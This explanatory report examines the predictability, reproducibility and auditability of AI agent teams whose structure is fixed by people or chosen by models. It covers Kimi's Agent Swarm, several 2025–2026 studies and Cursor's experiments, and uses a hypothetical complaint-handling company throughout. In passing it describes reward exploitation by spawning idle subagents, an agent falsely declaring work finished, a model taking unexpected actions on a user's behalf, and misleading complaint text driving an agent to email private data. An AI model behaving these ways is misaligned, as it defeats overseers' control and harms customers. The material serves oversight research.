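# Predictability and auditability of self-organizing and fixed-structure agent teams

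## Who chooses the structure of an agent team, and what overseers need from it

An agent team is a group of AI agents, each built on a language model, that divide the work on a task among them. The best-known early teams date from 2023 and wrote software. Companies now also use teams for web research, financial analysis and customer service. A team's structure is how many agents it has, what each one does, and which agents hand work to which others. People wrote the structure of the early teams before the first task arrived. In many newer teams, a language model writes it, sometimes for each request and sometimes while the work is under way.

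That shift is hardest on whoever has to approve the team, monitor it, and explain afterwards why it did something wrong. This person could read the structure of the older kind of team before it ran, but the newer kind may not have a structure to read by then.

### Agents, roles, tools and permissions

A language model takes in text and returns text. A developer turns it into an agent by writing a program that runs it in a loop. The program sends the model instructions and a task. The model returns either a result or a request to use a tool, which is a function the program can run, such as searching the web, looking something up in a database or using an email account. The program runs the function, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, until the model returns a result or the program reaches a limit on steps.

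A role is only text instructing one agent on its part of the work. ChatDev, an early software-writing team, had a chief executive whose prompt, reprinted in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), consists of a statement that the model is Chief Executive Officer and a list of duties. Such text does change what a model produces. When Qian, Liu and colleagues removed the roles from the prompts in *ChatDev* (2023), the share of generated programs that would run fell from 88% to 58%. A programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role mentioned a preference for them, but wrote only command-line programs without that line.

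Permissions are limits that the surrounding program enforces on which tools an agent can call and which files or records it can open. They are easily confused with roles, but an overseer needs to distinguish the two. An agent whose role includes an instruction not to send email will probably comply, but an agent without permission to send email cannot do so, whatever its role contains.

A team design is the full description of a team: its agents, their roles, models, tools and permissions, and who passes what to whom.

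A hypothetical company uses agents to answer customer complaints. This is an ordinary use. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI named customer service among the purposes of the agent-hosting service it launched in November 2026 (凤凰网, *Kimi发布托管智能体服务*, 2026). The company's engineers design a team of three agents. A record reader looks up the customer's history and summarizes whatever bears on the complaint. A drafter writes a reply from the complaint and the summary. A reviewer checks the reply and sends it if it is good enough. Only the record reader can open customer records, and only the reviewer can send email.

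This is a fixed team, meaning that people designed it before the task arrived and the design stays the same from one complaint to the next. Even before seeing a complaint, its overseer knows that no agent can both open a customer's file and write to the outside world.

### Who fixes the structure, and when

ChatDev and its contemporary MetaGPT are the standard examples of teams whose structure people fixed in advance, and both are modeled on a software company. In ChatDev, work passes through design, coding and testing phases, which Qian and colleagues split into five subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask in conversation. One gives instructions and the other carries them out, and only the solution they agree on goes to the next phase. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles in ChatDev: chief executive officer, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer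 and tester.

*MetaGPT* (2023) took its order of work from the standard operating procedures of human firms. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a system design, a project manager breaks the design into tasks, an engineer writes the files one at a time, and a quality engineer tests them. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which reran MetaGPT's original code as a baseline, describes a typical problem with this rigid structure. Because each role works from the previous role's output, files accumulate where the architect's plan put them, even if the task requires them somewhere else. *OrgAgent* (2026) still follows the corporate style, with people defining a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a drafter and a reviewer.

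The next step away from this is to have a model, called a generator, write the design. The resulting team is called a generated team. The design is often a workflow script, a program that starts the agents and passes results between them. *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts generators by how often they write a design. Some, such as ADAS and AFlow, automatically search for a good design for a whole kind of task, then reuse it for every later task of that kind. Others, such as ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner, write a new design for each request. It is worth an engineer spending an afternoon on a design that will run ten thousand times, but usually not on one that will run once.

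Some systems don't fit neatly into one category. In *Think-on-Process*, a model generates the sequence of steps, but the roles that carry them out are ready-made ones from ChatDev, chosen by people. Xu and colleagues count Flow among the systems that create a design for each request, but it also revises that design during the run as results come in.

Suppose the complaint company replaces its fixed team with a generator that writes a team for each complaint, assigning one agent to a late parcel and four to a disputed charge. A customer then complains about a billing error that runs through a year of statements, and the generator gives a single agent, a "case resolver", access to both the customer records and outgoing email. This breaks no rule, because the generator was allowed to grant each permission and nobody had thought to forbid the combination. But the engineers had kept the two separate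 in the fixed team, perhaps without much noticing, and that separation is gone for this complaint. If the agent mixes up two customers, or if the complaint contains text written to mislead a model, the agent can email private data out of the company without going through a second agent.

A generator finishes once it has written the design, but an orchestrator keeps working during the run. It starts other agents and assigns them work, so the team grows as the task proceeds. *SwarmBench* (2026) treats this as the defining feature of an "agent swarm". At each step, the orchestrator checks the current state and may create another subagent (an agent that works under it), choosing its role, model, tools and background information at that point.

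The last kind is the self-organizing team, whose agents settle their own roles or connections during the task. In an experiment in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), eight agents came up with 5,006 different roles over many tasks.

For the overseer of the complaint company, each arrangement leaves something different to read before a given complaint comes in.

| Who chooses the structure | When | What the overseer can read beforehand |
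|---|---|---|
| People | Before any task | The whole design, and the people who wrote it can explain it |
| A generator | Once for all complaints | The whole design, though no person wrote it |
| A generator | Once per complaint | The generator's instructions and the tools and permissions it may hand out; the design appears just before it runs |
| An orchestrator | During the work | The orchestrator's instructions and its limits on agents and steps; the design is complete only when the run ends |
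| The agents themselves | During the work | The rules by which agents take turns or share information, and the tools open to them |

### Kimi's Agent Swarm

Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm is the best example of an orchestrator to study, because the company has published a fair amount about it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) ranks the version built on the Kimi K2.5 model as the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator among those it covers. According to Moonshot's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, the product began when an employee gave up on a fixed design. She was writing a program to collect stock-market news, reached the hundredth line of if-else rules, and realized that she was coding a multi-agent system by hand.

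The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can search, browse, run code, and use two tools for creating and directing subagents. The first tool creates a subagent from a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its role. The orchestrator has no list of roles to pick from. The second tool assigns a task to a named subagent, which returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator can launch many subagents at once.

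The published definition of the tool for creating subagents has fields for a name and a prompt, but none for permissions. The prompt is supposed to cover the subagent's "role, capabilities, and boundaries", so any boundary the orchestrator sets is a written instruction to the model. In Moonshot's tests, the surrounding program did enforce some limits. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, it capped the orchestrator at 15 steps and each subagent at 100. These caps limited how many steps a subagent could take, but not what it did in them.

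Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, and left the subagents frozen: they ran on fixed earlier versions of the model that the training did not alter. The reason was the difficulty of assigning credit. A right answer from the team doesn't mean that every subagent did its job, and a wrong one doesn't mean that they all failed, so training everyone at once would have rewarded some bad work and punished some good. ("Frozen" refers to the model's weights. A frozen subagent can still act differently on two runs of the same prompt, because the model picks its words partly at random and because the web pages it reads may have changed.)

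The score had three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(performance)

The performance term measures how well the team did the task. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because early in training it tended to do all the work itself. The orchestrator could exploit this reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the finish term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only performance is rewarded. No term rewards the orchestrator for building the same team when it gets the same request again, or for building a team that a person could follow, though it might do either anyway.

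Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, measured in "critical steps". Each stage counts as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator spends one step starting three subagents, and they need 10, 20 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. This is the right measure for a user waiting on an answer, but an overseer who wants to check what the agents did has to read all 71 steps.

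One of the report's demonstrations illustrates how far such a team can be predicted. A user pointed the system at a folder of video-game recordings and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator found 32 videos in the folder, totalling about 40 gigabytes, and created one subagent per video, following an instruction file that called for subagents on large videos. Anyone who had looked in the folder and read that file could have guessed the 32. After reading the results, though, the orchestrator decided to create nine more subagents to cut highlight clips for the page. The user had not asked for clips, so nobody could have predicted these nine from the request.

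At its launch in January 2026, the swarm could run up to 100 subagents at once. The April release, built on Kimi K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* repeats those figures but names the newer Kimi K3 as the swarm's current model. The survey grades the evidence for the 300 figure slightly lower than for the 100 because it rests on product announcements. That evidence also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

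The swarm performs better than a single agent. On BrowseComp it scored 78.4%, against 60.6% for Kimi K2.5 alone. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, it scored 79.0% against 72.7%, and it reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. But a single agent that discarded its history whenever its memory filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot did not compare the swarm with a team that people had designed for the same work, so these results don't show whether any of the gain came from letting the orchestrator choose the structure.

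Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists as a limitation that the model now in charge "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets small problems or an unclear request. The company advises users who need firm boundaries to write more explicit constraints into the prompt, which here means the role. For the complaint company, those constraints would be instructions that the case resolver might not follow.

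### Four things an overseer may want

People who ask for a team they can "control" may want any of four things, and a team can have one of them without another.

Predictability is how well an overseer can say in advance what a team will look like and do. Reproducibility is how far repeating a task gives the same team design, the same actions and the same result. A fixed design doesn't guarantee both, because it settles who is on the team and who talks to whom, but not what they will say. In ChatDev, the roles and their order were known beforehand, but a conversation between two agents ended when two successive changes left the code as it was, or else after ten rounds, so its length depended on what the agents wrote. The agents also added features that the requirements had not mentioned, such as a graphical interface or a harder level in a game. Qian and colleagues count these additions as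 a benefit, and for a toy game they probably are.

The overseer of the complaint team of three can likewise promise that every email passes through the reviewer, but no one can promise that the reviewer will notice a refund the drafter made up, or a detail from the customer's file that the record reader should have left out of the summary.

Reproducibility without predictability takes a little more arranging. Suppose the generator at the complaint company writes a strange but effective team for a disputed charge, and an engineer saves the script. Nobody could have described that team the day before, but the company can now run the same design as often as it likes. Only the design is repeatable. The agents' actions will still vary, and so will the design if the engineer throws the script away and asks the generator again. Xu and colleagues found that the two generators they examined, AFlow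 and ScoreFlow, often wrote different designs for identically worded requests.

Auditability is whether a run leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct it, check it against rules and assign responsibility. Because an audit happens after the run, a team can be auditable even if nobody could have predicted what it would do. A user of Agent Swarm can watch subagents appear and see which tools they call, which websites they visit and what each one produces. This live display isn't a record, but if the service stores all of that information in a form nobody can secretly alter, an overseer could reconstruct the run afterwards. The orchestrator's own history isn't an adequate substitute, because subagents return only selected results to it. Recollections are even less reliable. Moonshot has twice described a demonstration in which the swarm looks for the top three creators in each of 100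 YouTube niches. The launch announcement reports 100 subagents, while the later help page reports 300, above a caption that still gives 100. The company may have run the demonstration again on a newer version, but readers can't tell without a log.

The fixed complaint team can have the opposite problem. If the engineers never switched on logging, the overseer knows the whole design but still can't tell whether a bad letter came from the record reader pulling the wrong file or the drafter misreading the right one.

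Accountability is the ability to determine whether rules were kept and who must answer if they were not. Good evidence helps with this but is not enough. Suppose the case resolver emails one customer's statements to another, and the log holds the design, every prompt, every lookup and the message itself. The overseer can show exactly what happened, but the company had no rule against giving one agent both access to the records and permission to send messages, and it is unclear who must answer for the error. The engineer who wrote the generator's instructions never saw this design. The head of customer service approved "an AI system for complaints" a year ago and has not looked at it since. The supplier of the model points out that the company chose which permissions to offer. With the team of three, there was little doubt about who was responsible, because an engineer had written the design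 and a manager had signed it off. The company had never decided who approves a design that no person wrote, so even a complete log cannot show who was responsible for approving the generated one.

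## Choosing how much of the structure to leave to the model

Letting a model choose a team's structure makes it harder to predict what the team will do and to establish afterwards who approved it. A company should get something in return, and the benefit usually promised is better work. That claim is hard to check because very few experiments compare a human-written structure with a model-chosen one while keeping everything else the same.

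### Free roles in a fixed order

The largest attempt is the experiment in which Dochkina counted 5,006 role names from eight agents. It appeared in March 2026 and covers eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Its main variable is the protocol, the rules for how agents take turns and decide who does what.

In the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and gives each of the others a role and a phase of the work. The others then work in parallel. In the Sequential protocol, people fix the order in which the agents take turns but not their roles. Each agent reads the task and any work already finished, picks a role to suit, and does its part. An agent can also sit out if it has nothing to add.

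Broadcast and Shared leave the order open too. Under Broadcast, all the agents announce their intended roles simultaneously, then read each other's announcements and make their final choices. Under Shared, agents have a memory of the roles taken on earlier tasks, but they all choose and work at once, so no agent knows what the others are doing on the current task. At the complaint company, a Shared team might well write three replies and review none of them. Dochkina blames this kind of duplication for Shared's poor scores.

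The synthetic tasks came in four levels. An L1 task stays within one field, such as a security review of a programming interface. An L3 task has several phases that depend on each other, and an L4 task adds conflicting interests and missing information. A model outside the team judged each solution for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, giving 1 to 4 points for each. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

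| Protocol | What an agent sees before it starts work | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini, L3 and L4 | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, L3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that the coordinating agent gave it | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | The roles that agents took on earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

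Sequential also beat Coordinator with two other models, by 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2 and by 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5. On the judge's 16-point scale, the Claude teams scored 14 under Sequential and a little over 12 under Coordinator.

Sequential's 14% gain over the Coordinator is a gain over another model-chosen arrangement, not over the "designed structures" in the paper's title, because the Coordinator is itself a model that assigns new roles for every task. Sequential agents also differ from the Coordinator's agents in two ways at once. They choose their own roles, and they read all the earlier work, so the sixteenth agent can repair the work of the other fifteen. The Coordinator's agents work in parallel and can't do that. A team with human-written roles, working in the same fixed order, might do just as well as Sequential, but the protocol comparison doesn't include one.

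A smaller test compared free roles with fixed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams of eight scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed, a gain of 3.5%. With GLM-5, letting the agents choose lowered the score by 9.6%, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that self-organization suits only models above some threshold of ability. That is plausible, but it is based on only two models, and she gives no significance test for either difference. Claude's gain is about a third of a point on the judge's sixteen-point total. That isn't much of a reason for a company to give up a fixed team that its people can already read and sign off.

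She also points out that Claude scored 0.689 in an experiment with assigned roles and set connections, compared with 0.875 under Sequential, and takes this as a sign that strong models benefit from freedom. But DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 with assigned roles to 0.829 under Sequential. The experiments differed in team size and other conditions, so neither comparison is conclusive.

Adding agents didn't help either. On L1 tasks, teams of 64 scored 0.964 and teams of 256 scored 0.967, but the larger teams cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45% of their agents didn't take part. An overseer of the larger team has to account for four times as many agents without getting better work.

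It is hard to tell how much of the variety in the 5,006 role names is just wording, though the number looks alarming to anyone who has to review such teams. "Refund analyst" and "refund specialist" would count as two names even if the agents did the same work. In one sample, sixteen agents on ten tasks came up with 115 names. When the team grew from 8 agents to 64, the total rose only from 5,006 to 5,010, which would be odd if each extra agent brought a new speciality. Counting names is not enough to measure how much the teams themselves vary. A new role name also doesn't change an agent's permissions.

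Other limits matter more. No human graded the solutions, and a model judge that favours long answers would distort the ranking if one protocol produced longer ones. The judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between series of experiments, so scores from different series aren't comparable. The abstract gives 25,000 tasks, but the table of experiments adds up to about 20,810, which the text elsewhere gives as the number of configurations. Some suppliers also limited how fast Dochkina could call their models, which left some runs unfinished and may have skewed the sample. The low scores for Shared, the freest of the four protocols, are still a useful warning, because the pilot compared all four with the same model, tasks and number of agents.

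### Teams of equals

A team can have even less structure, with no roles and no fixed order. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team could match its best member. Four agents answered a question separately, discussed it for four rounds in random speaking order, and then decided by majority vote.

On five standard benchmarks, teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a demanding baseline, roughly the score a team would get if it chose a correct member's answer on every question where at least one member was right. The shortfall mostly disappears when teams are compared with the best single model.

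| Benchmark (100 questions each) | Team | Team that knew whom to trust | Best single model | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
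| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The ordinary team did much worse than its best member only in mathematics. When the researchers told the team which agent was most expert on each question, it beat the best single model on four of the five, but a team in practical use would rarely have that information.

The stronger evidence comes from exercises that psychologists devised for human groups, such as ranking fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the correct ranking and the reasons behind it. The team's error was still 78.7% higher than that agent's alone, and telling the team which agent was the expert didn't help (81.8%). The transcripts show that this happened because the other agents kept proposing a middle position, and the more they did so, the worse the team scored. Larger teams did worse relative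 to their expert. These experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, chosen because they were cheap, and stronger models may defer to the expert more readily.

At the complaint company, only one agent may have read the customer's file, which shows that the company owes her £40. If that agent discusses the case as an equal with two others that haven't seen the file and conclude she is owed nothing, the team may settle on £15. The same tendency to compromise can also limit harm, since one agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage. Pappu and colleagues sensibly advise companies to specify roles and workflows explicitly, but they didn't test whether written roles would prevent such compromises. They compared teams of equals with single models and with other ways of voting and debating.

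Engineers at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a different problem with agents of equal status. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they let agents claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Even after the engineers replaced the lock, agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

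Agents of equal rank can do better if a formula decides whose answers each one reads. *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) describes SelfOrg, a system in which four agents first answer separately. A small model converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and a program measures how close each answer is to the average of all four. Each agent then reads the answers that are similar to its own but closer to the average, and writes a new one. After at most three rounds, the program returns the answer closest to the average.

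With a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, SelfOrg averaged 45.05% over seven benchmarks, while a single agent scored 41.24% and five other team methods scored between 18.9% and 37.8%. With a 72-billion-parameter model, its advantage over a single agent shrank to 1.13 points (68.95% against 67.82%). This seems to contradict Dochkina, who found that freedom helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one. But her agents, unlike SelfOrg's, had to judge their own abilities. The connections between SelfOrg's agents change on every question, but the formula that sets them stays the same, so an overseer can read it in advance. The formula's weakness is that it assumes right answers agree and wrong ones differ. If three agents make the same mistake, it ranks the one correct agent last.

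### Plans that change during the work

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* introduced LATTE in May 2026, a system with fixed rules for which agents may change the plan and how. A lead agent and four workers share a task graph, which shows the subtasks and which ones must finish before others can start. The lead creates the first version. A worker can add a subtask it discovers, claim one that is ready, and mark its own as finished. Only the lead can assign a subtask, take back a stalled one, force one closed, or order a check.

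The researchers ran 300 trials on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library, with two models and five kinds of team. Average accuracy was 79.7% for LATTE, 73.9% for equal agents, 70.1% for teams whose lead handed out all the work, 57.6% for teams that had to keep the lead's first chart, and 33.9% for MetaGPT. LATTE's advantage in accuracy over equal agents could be due to chance (p = 0.16). LATTE was also less wasteful, and that difference was not due to chance. Its agents overwrote each other's work about 4 times per trial, against 35 times among equal agents, and a successful trial took 148,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 419,000 for equal agents.

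The results for each task are more useful to an overseer than the average. In debugging, where agents find out what is wrong as they go, LATTE scored 100% and the frozen chart scored 44%. In the library task, where the instructions listed every function in advance, both scored 40%, although LATTE used fewer tokens. Most customer complaints probably resemble the library task, because the steps are the same each time, but a billing error that runs through a year of statements is closer to debugging.

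A model also drew the frozen chart, so these results don't quite compare human design with model design. Only MetaGPT had a structure designed by people, and they designed it for producing new software. Its 32% in debugging may therefore reflect a poor match with the task more than any general weakness of fixed teams.

Engineers at Cursor reached a similar compromise by trial and error. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what they tried after a team of equal agents failed. First, a planner wrote the whole plan, an executor handed it out to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This was too rigid, because the slowest worker held up the rest and the plan couldn't change when new problems appeared. So the engineers gave planning, supervision, reviewing, merging and several other duties to a single agent. That agent stopped launching workers, did the work itself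 and declared the job finished too early.

In the design they kept, planners only plan and workers only carry out tasks. A planner can create further planners for parts of its area. Workers don't talk to each other. Each has its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that assigned the work. People fixed the two roles and the route that work takes, but the number of agents grows with the job. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure "is somewhere in the middle".

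This is a company's account of its own product, without controlled comparisons for the early designs. The showpiece was a web browser that the agents wrote in about a week, and Fortune (2026) called the project buggy, incomplete and expensive. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports a later, more careful test. In July 2026 the company gave its old and new systems the same models and the same time to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, and the old one passed 11% to 77%.

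Both systems let planners decide how to divide the work. Many of the engineers' additions to the new system were rules for how agents work together. Planners had to record design decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent settled conflicting edits, and the system blocked changes to any file that had grown too large until another agent had split it. In the runs with Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits before the engineers paused it, and the new one produced fewer than a thousand. Cursor's self-organizing team worked better with more fixed rules, although the company changed too many things at once to tell which rule helped most.

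### Matching a structure to a kind of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the best structure depends in large part on the kind of task. The argument for letting a model choose the structure every time would be stronger if the best choice depended on the details of each request. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four team structures across six benchmarks and up to nine models, 260 combinations in all. Every structure got the same tools, task prompts and computing budget.

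In financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent (0.631 versus 0.349). In a Minecraft planning task, every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In the transcripts, teams split a three-step job unnecessarily. One agent looked up a recipe that was available at once, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting.

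Kim and colleagues used measurements of this kind to build a statistical model that picked the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations. The model was much worse at predicting the actual scores, explaining only about 37% of the variation, but choosing a structure requires only the ranking. An engineer can test a few structures on a sample of complaints, choose one and write it down, without a generator designing a new team for each customer. One of Kim and colleagues' rules of thumb is that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent gets more than about 45% of a task right.

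Their most quoted safety figures are that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, and agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, judging by the tokens in the transcripts, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

The benchmark closest to the complaint company's work is WorkBench, which consists of common business activities. The four team structures scored between 11% below and 6% above a single agent on it, so the company might not need a team for quality alone. Its best reason for having three agents is to keep customer records and email apart, and a model that designs teams for accuracy won't necessarily preserve that separation.

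### What to fix and what to leave free

An overseer can fix some parts of a team's design and leave others to the model, because the case for fixing each part is different.

Permissions are the clearest case for keeping part of the structure fixed. The gains in these experiments came from changes to roles, order, connections and plans. None came from letting agents decide which tools and files they could use, so a company that fixes permissions gives up no benefit measured in these experiments. The drawback is that an agent will occasionally meet a complaint it lacks the access to resolve, and will have to stop and ask a person.

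Approval points are harder to decide on. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a role from the effect of the right to approve. Teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer worked on mathematics and science problems. An answer went to an outside evaluator only when the reviewer approved it. The evaluator knew the correct answer, and returned a verdict and a hint if the team was wrong. In some runs the researchers deleted every role instruction but kept the same three agents, order and budget.

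Without roles, the agents stopped dividing the work and each tended to solve the whole problem, but the team's first answers were no less accurate. Teams without roles also recovered more often from a wrong first answer, apparently because reviewers with a written role kept withholding approval, so their teams collected fewer hints. In a test with one model on 400 problems, the researchers kept the role prompts but forced the team to submit an answer in every cycle, and the share of failures it recovered from rose from 0.198 to 0.613.

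The complaint company still has reason to keep its reviewer. In this experiment, a wrong submission only used up part of the budget, and it brought back a hint. At the company, a wrong email reaches a customer, and there is no evaluator with the right answer to correct it. The lesson for the company from Yang and colleagues is that a strict reviewer needs something to learn from, such as a program that checks a proposed refund against the ledger before anything is sent.

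Cursor's experience supports the same conclusion. Its engineers once made all work pass through a single "integrator" agent, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Lin reports that they removed it and accepted a small, steady rate of errors. That is reasonable for code that other agents can repair an hour later. It makes sense to require approval before any action the team can't undo, and to require it sparingly elsewhere. LATTE let the lead agent decide whether to order a check, and it did so in only 19% of trials. A company that has promised to check every letter can't leave that decision to an agent. Frequent human involvement was normal in late 2025. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study in which 68% of agents in production use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

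It makes sense to set the order of work in advance where one stage depends on another. Dochkina's best protocol had a fixed order, and the Minecraft teams did badly at a job that a single agent could do straight through. A fixed order takes time, since sixteen agents working one after another take sixteen turns. It also doesn't guarantee a review, because agents in the Sequential protocol choose their own roles and may sit out. If a check has to happen, people need to set the reviewer's role in advance as well as its place in the order.

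It also helps to test models in different roles and then fix the assignments in advance. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that putting two models in their stronger roles raised accuracy by up to 44%, and that swapping them could lower it by 36%. Costs varied even more in the SQLite test, where Lin reports $1,339 for a strong planner with cheap workers and $10,565 for one strong model in every role, with similar quality.

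There is a better case for letting the model choose how finely to divide a task, how many workers to start (up to a ceiling) and what to write in their role prompts. LATTE and Cursor left these choices open, and debugging shows that a frozen plan can perform poorly when the work is unfamiliar. The GLM-5 result suggests writing the roles by hand when the model is weaker. Enforcing roles in software can also keep runs from finishing. When Yang and colleagues made agents use strict message formats, so that the planner had no field in which to write an answer, 8% to 17% of runs used up their allowed retries without finishing.

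The complaint company could combine these choices. Its engineers would keep the order of reading, drafting, review and sending, and keep record access separate from email. Within the drafting stage, a model could decide how to organize the work. For the year of faulty statements, it might start twelve agents and choose their names, giving each a copy of one month and no access to anything else. The overseer wouldn't know the number of agents beforehand, but she could still promise that none of them can email a customer.

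Dochkina proposes a more general division into three rings. Only humans may change the innermost ring, which covers the organization's mission, its values and the agents' right to sit out. In the middle ring, which covers metrics, governance and audit, the system proposes changes and humans approve them. In the outer ring, which covers the protocols, the system adjusts coordination parameters, batch sizes and thresholds by itself, testing alternatives against each other. She calls the scheme theoretical, and no experiment has yet used it to govern a team.

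The appealing idea that humans should keep control of the purposes and leave the methods to the system fits awkwardly with her own results. Protocol made a 44% difference to quality in the pilot, and the fixed order that worked best came from people, yet the outer ring hands protocols over to the system. None of the three rings covers permissions. Whether a case resolver may have access to both the customer records and an email account sounds like a question of method, so a company that adopted the rings as they stand could easily leave it to the system.

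## Measuring and predicting how a team's structure varies between runs

An overseer who lets a model choose part of a team's structure needs to know how much that part will vary. Suppose an engineer at the complaint company gives the generator the same disputed charge on Monday and Tuesday. Monday's design has three agents and the ledger check comes first, while Tuesday's has four agents and the check comes last. This is variation in the design. The engineer then saves Monday's design and runs it twice. The record reader opens a year of statements on the first run and a single month on the second, which is variation in the actions. If the customer gets £40 after one run and nothing after the other, the result varies too.

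A team can vary in one way between runs without varying in another. For example, teams with two very different designs can both pay the customer her £40. Variation in results is the easiest to measure, because a benchmark needs only the final answer. But an overseer who has promised to keep customer records separate from email needs to measure how the designs vary.

### Why the same request doesn't give the same run

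One source of variation is the randomness deliberately used in generating text. For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. Each token's probabilities depend on the tokens before it, so one different token near the start of a design ("two" agents instead of "three") can change everything after it.

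Runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. *The Non-Determinism Tax* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports a test on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

The cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Differences this small change which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long design has many places where that can happen.

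Rounding would give the same error every time if the sums always ran in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order varies because a server processes many customers' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip splits up its sums. The team that the complaint company gets may therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy its supplier was at that moment.

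Engineers can remove this effect at some loss of speed. SGLang, a program for running models on servers, has a mode whose calculations don't depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode slows the server by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the lab's original version. The mode also lets users fix the random seed, so that runs at a higher temperature repeat too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, regularly recalculates a short stretch of it in a fixed way, and goes back if the two results differ. The extra work falls mainly on the requests that need exact repetition, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which treats the problem as one of engineering and cost. A company that rents its model over the internet depends on the supplier to offer such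 a mode.

A generator that always produces the same team for the same text can still produce different teams when customers word the same complaint differently, as in "You charged me twice" and "there's a duplicate payment on my bill."

A supplier can also replace a model without changing its name, perhaps with a cheaper copy that uses less precise numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions earlier work that detects such a swap by comparing outputs that should match. This is harder with a generator whose designs vary anyway, because one changed design doesn't prove that the model was replaced. Engineers would have to compare many designs from before and after the suspected change.

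### Scoring how alike two designs are

Dochkina counted role names, while Xu and colleagues devised two scores for RobustFlow that compare designs by their steps and the connections between them. They represent each design as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to any other that needs its output.

Suppose the company's reference design has five steps in a row:

A. look up the customer's record
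B. check the refund against the ledger
C. draft a reply
D. review the reply
E. email the reply

For a reworded version of the same complaint, the generator writes A–C–B–F, where F posts the reply to the customer's online account.

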